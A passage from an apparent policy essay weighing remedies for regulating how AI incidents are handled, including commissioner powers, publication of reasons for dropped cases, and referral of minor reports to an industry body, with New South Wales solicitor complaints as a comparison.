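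Some of the remedies depend on each other. A commissioner cannot take over a case without knowing about it, so the power to do so depends on outside intake. It also requires a budget for engineers and a right to see the original logs. An independent majority is probably the weakest remedy on its own, because part-time board members will rely heavily on the staff who investigate and write the recommendations.

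A body could publish its reasons with little effort, but it would have to include the cases it drops, since those are the ones a conflict of interest is most likely to lead it to hide. A developer could fairly object to publishing details that would help someone repeat the attack. The body could withhold those details until the developer had fixed the flaw, while still publishing the dates, the rule at issue and its grounds for closing the case. The bookings company should receive the reasons directly and have the right to ask for a review, because it may be the only outsider with both an interest in the case and some evidence of its own.

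Referral is less useful for AI than for solicitors. In New South Wales, it lets a small public office share thousands of complaints, many of them minor, with an association that has the staff to deal with them. A handful of AI developers would probably have few enough serious incidents for an outside regulator to decide them all. If developers also had to report every near miss, the number of reports could grow quickly. The regulator might then let an industry body analyse the minor ones, provided the regulator received the original reports and checked a sample of those the industry body thought harmless.
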